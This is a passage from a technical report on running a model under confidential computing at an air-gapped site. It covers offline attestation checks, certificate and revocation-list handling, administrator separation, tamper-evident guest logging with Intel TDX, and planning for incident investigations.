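An air-gapped site can check attestation reports without contacting the manufacturer each time if it has already brought in the information it needs. In the standard division of roles, as Eisoldt and colleagues describe it, an attester produces evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. Endorsers vouch for the hardware, and reference value providers supply the measurements the verifier should expect.

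On the analyst's network, the attesters are the virtual machine and its GPU, the verifier is a local server, and the relying party is the key broker. The endorsers are AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, which are outside the network. The agency's software team supplies the expected measurements for its own images, and NVIDIA supplies those for the GPU's firmware.

The process would work as follows:

1. Staff on a connected network download the manufacturers' certificates, firmware information and lists of revoked certificates, and check the signatures.
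2. They carry the files across the air gap. A second person checks the signatures again on the isolated side, using root certificates that the agency obtained separately.
3. When a virtual machine starts, the local verifier sends it a random number, and the machine returns a new report containing that number.
4. The verifier checks the report against the imported files and the agency's own list of approved chips and software.
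5. The broker releases the key if the result meets its policy.

The report itself is always new, so only the imported information can be out of date.

#### Certificates that change with the firmware

An AMD chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, so the matching certificate changes after an update. A site with 50 servers and two processors in each would need 100 new certificates for every update. If staff install the firmware first and fetch the certificates later, the verifier will reject the site's servers in the meantime. So staff need to know each chip's identity and next firmware version before they go to the connected network to fetch the certificates.

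Requests for the certificates could also reveal to an observer how many processors a secret site has and when it updates them, because AMD's online service identifies each chip by its serial number. An agency could reduce this risk by collecting chip identities before delivery and requesting certificates from an office with no visible link to the site.

Intel's chain has more links. The quoting enclave signs the report with its attestation key, a second enclave certifies that key, and Intel certifies the second enclave's key. The verifier also needs signed information from Intel on which firmware versions have known flaws. Intel sets a next-update date for this information, usually about a month ahead, so a site that enforces the date has to import a new copy at least that often.

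#### Stale revocation lists

Manufacturers revoke a certificate when they learn that someone has stolen the key behind it. An isolated verifier continues to accept that key until somebody imports the new list. If a site imports files every 30 days and takes 3 days to check them, a certificate revoked just after one import could remain acceptable for

30 + 3 = 33 days.

The real exposure is longer, because a thief may use the key for months before the manufacturer finds out. The air gap limits the damage unless an insider can connect a machine to the internal network.

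Signatures prevent someone from altering a revocation list, but not from withholding it. If the lists are numbered in order, the verifier can reject any list older than the last one it accepted, but it cannot detect that a newer one exists outside the site. A second person on the connected network should therefore check independently that the site received the latest list. The verifier's clock also needs protection, because an administrator who turns it back can make an expired list look valid.

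The agency also has to decide what happens when a list expires. If the verifier rejects everything, a missed delivery could prevent the analyst's model from restarting. If it continues with the old list, an attacker gains time. One compromise is a short grace period during which two named people must approve each key release. For the agency's own chips, a local list lets staff remove a suspect processor immediately, without waiting for the manufacturer.

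Fortanix says it has solved part of this problem. Shaik writes that its product can verify reports offline and keep all keys on site, so that the trust infrastructure "remains fully self-contained" within the classified network. The product may well work offline, but trust in the chips still comes from their manufacturers. Shaik does not explain how a site should import certificates or handle an old revocation list. Shaik also claims that the key built into the chip prevents anyone from fabricating a report, but TEE.fail and the attacks on Milan disprove this. An official should ask to see the product reject an expired list, a revoked chip and a report that shows outdated firmware.

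At small isolated sites, the same few people may run the servers, carry files across the air gap and maintain the verifier. An administrator with all three duties could approve a vulnerable machine and then attack it. The verifier and broker should have different administrators from the host, even if the agency has to send someone from another site to approve changes.

### Monitoring a server that hides its memory

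Security teams often use the same access that confidential computing removes. They can inspect a virtual machine's memory from the host to find malicious software, or copy that memory after an incident. When the memory is encrypted, both methods fail. If an intruder gets into the guest through a flaw in the model server, the encryption also hides the intruder's activity from the host's security tools.

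Confidential computing only partly conflicts with user monitoring. The analyst's workstation is outside the TEE, so monitoring tools there can still record the question, the answer and any attempt to copy them. Such tools can also monitor host administrators' workstations, and the host can log the administrators' commands, server restarts and changes to firmware settings. Confidential computing mainly hides what happens inside the virtual machine, so the guest itself has to record that.

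#### Records from inside the guest

The simplest useful log records who sent each request and when, which documents the model fetched, and which version of the model answered. It does not need to contain the report or the summary if the workstation has already recorded them. Leaving them out avoids creating a second collection of secrets that log administrators could read. Document names can be sensitive too, so the guest should encrypt each entry so that only the audit team can read it.

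The guest should send its log entries promptly to a separate audit server, where neither host nor guest administrators can delete them. The host carries this traffic and can block it. If the guest numbers its entries, the audit server can detect that entry 4 is missing when it receives 3 and then 5. If the guest also sends a short message every minute, even when nobody is using the model, the server can detect when the host blocks all later entries, because the messages stop too. An interruption does not prove an attack, but someone should have to explain it.

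Intel's TDX can help protect the log's integrity. As Eisoldt and colleagues describe, it has four registers for measurements that the guest makes after its launch, and software can use the last one to record events after the operating system has started. The guest cannot overwrite the register's value. It can only add to it:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the event).

An auditor with the full list of events can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the value in a new attestation report. If someone has removed or changed an event, the values will differ. An intruder who takes over the guest can stop recording later events but cannot erase evidence already in the register. This partly supports Kashyap's idea of a continuous record, but it covers only the events that the guest's software measures, and it depends on TDX, which DDRop can undermine.

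#### Investigations after an incident

Investigators cannot switch on debugging on a running protected machine to read its memory. Under normal operation, the owner's settings determine at startup whether debugging is allowed. Restarting the machine to change this setting would erase the memory they want to examine. The new setting would also appear in the machine's attestation report, and under a sound policy the machine would not receive the key.

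An agency can prepare for an investigation by including a memory capture program in the approved image. The program would copy the guest's memory only after two authorised people signed an order. It would encrypt the copy so that the host administrator could deliver the file but only the investigators could read it. But the machine is designed to prevent its secrets from being copied, and an attacker who found a flaw in the program might be able to use it to copy them. Schambach and colleagues disabled such functions.

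Good logs could be enough for a server that handles one office's routine reports, but the capture program may be worth its risk where an agency must be able to establish exactly what an intruder saw. The official should decide which to use before granting authorisation. ANSSI likewise advises users to work out during design how they would detect a breach of integrity. Staff should then rehearse an investigation on a test machine, because they would otherwise discover a missing log or an unusable key only after a real incident.
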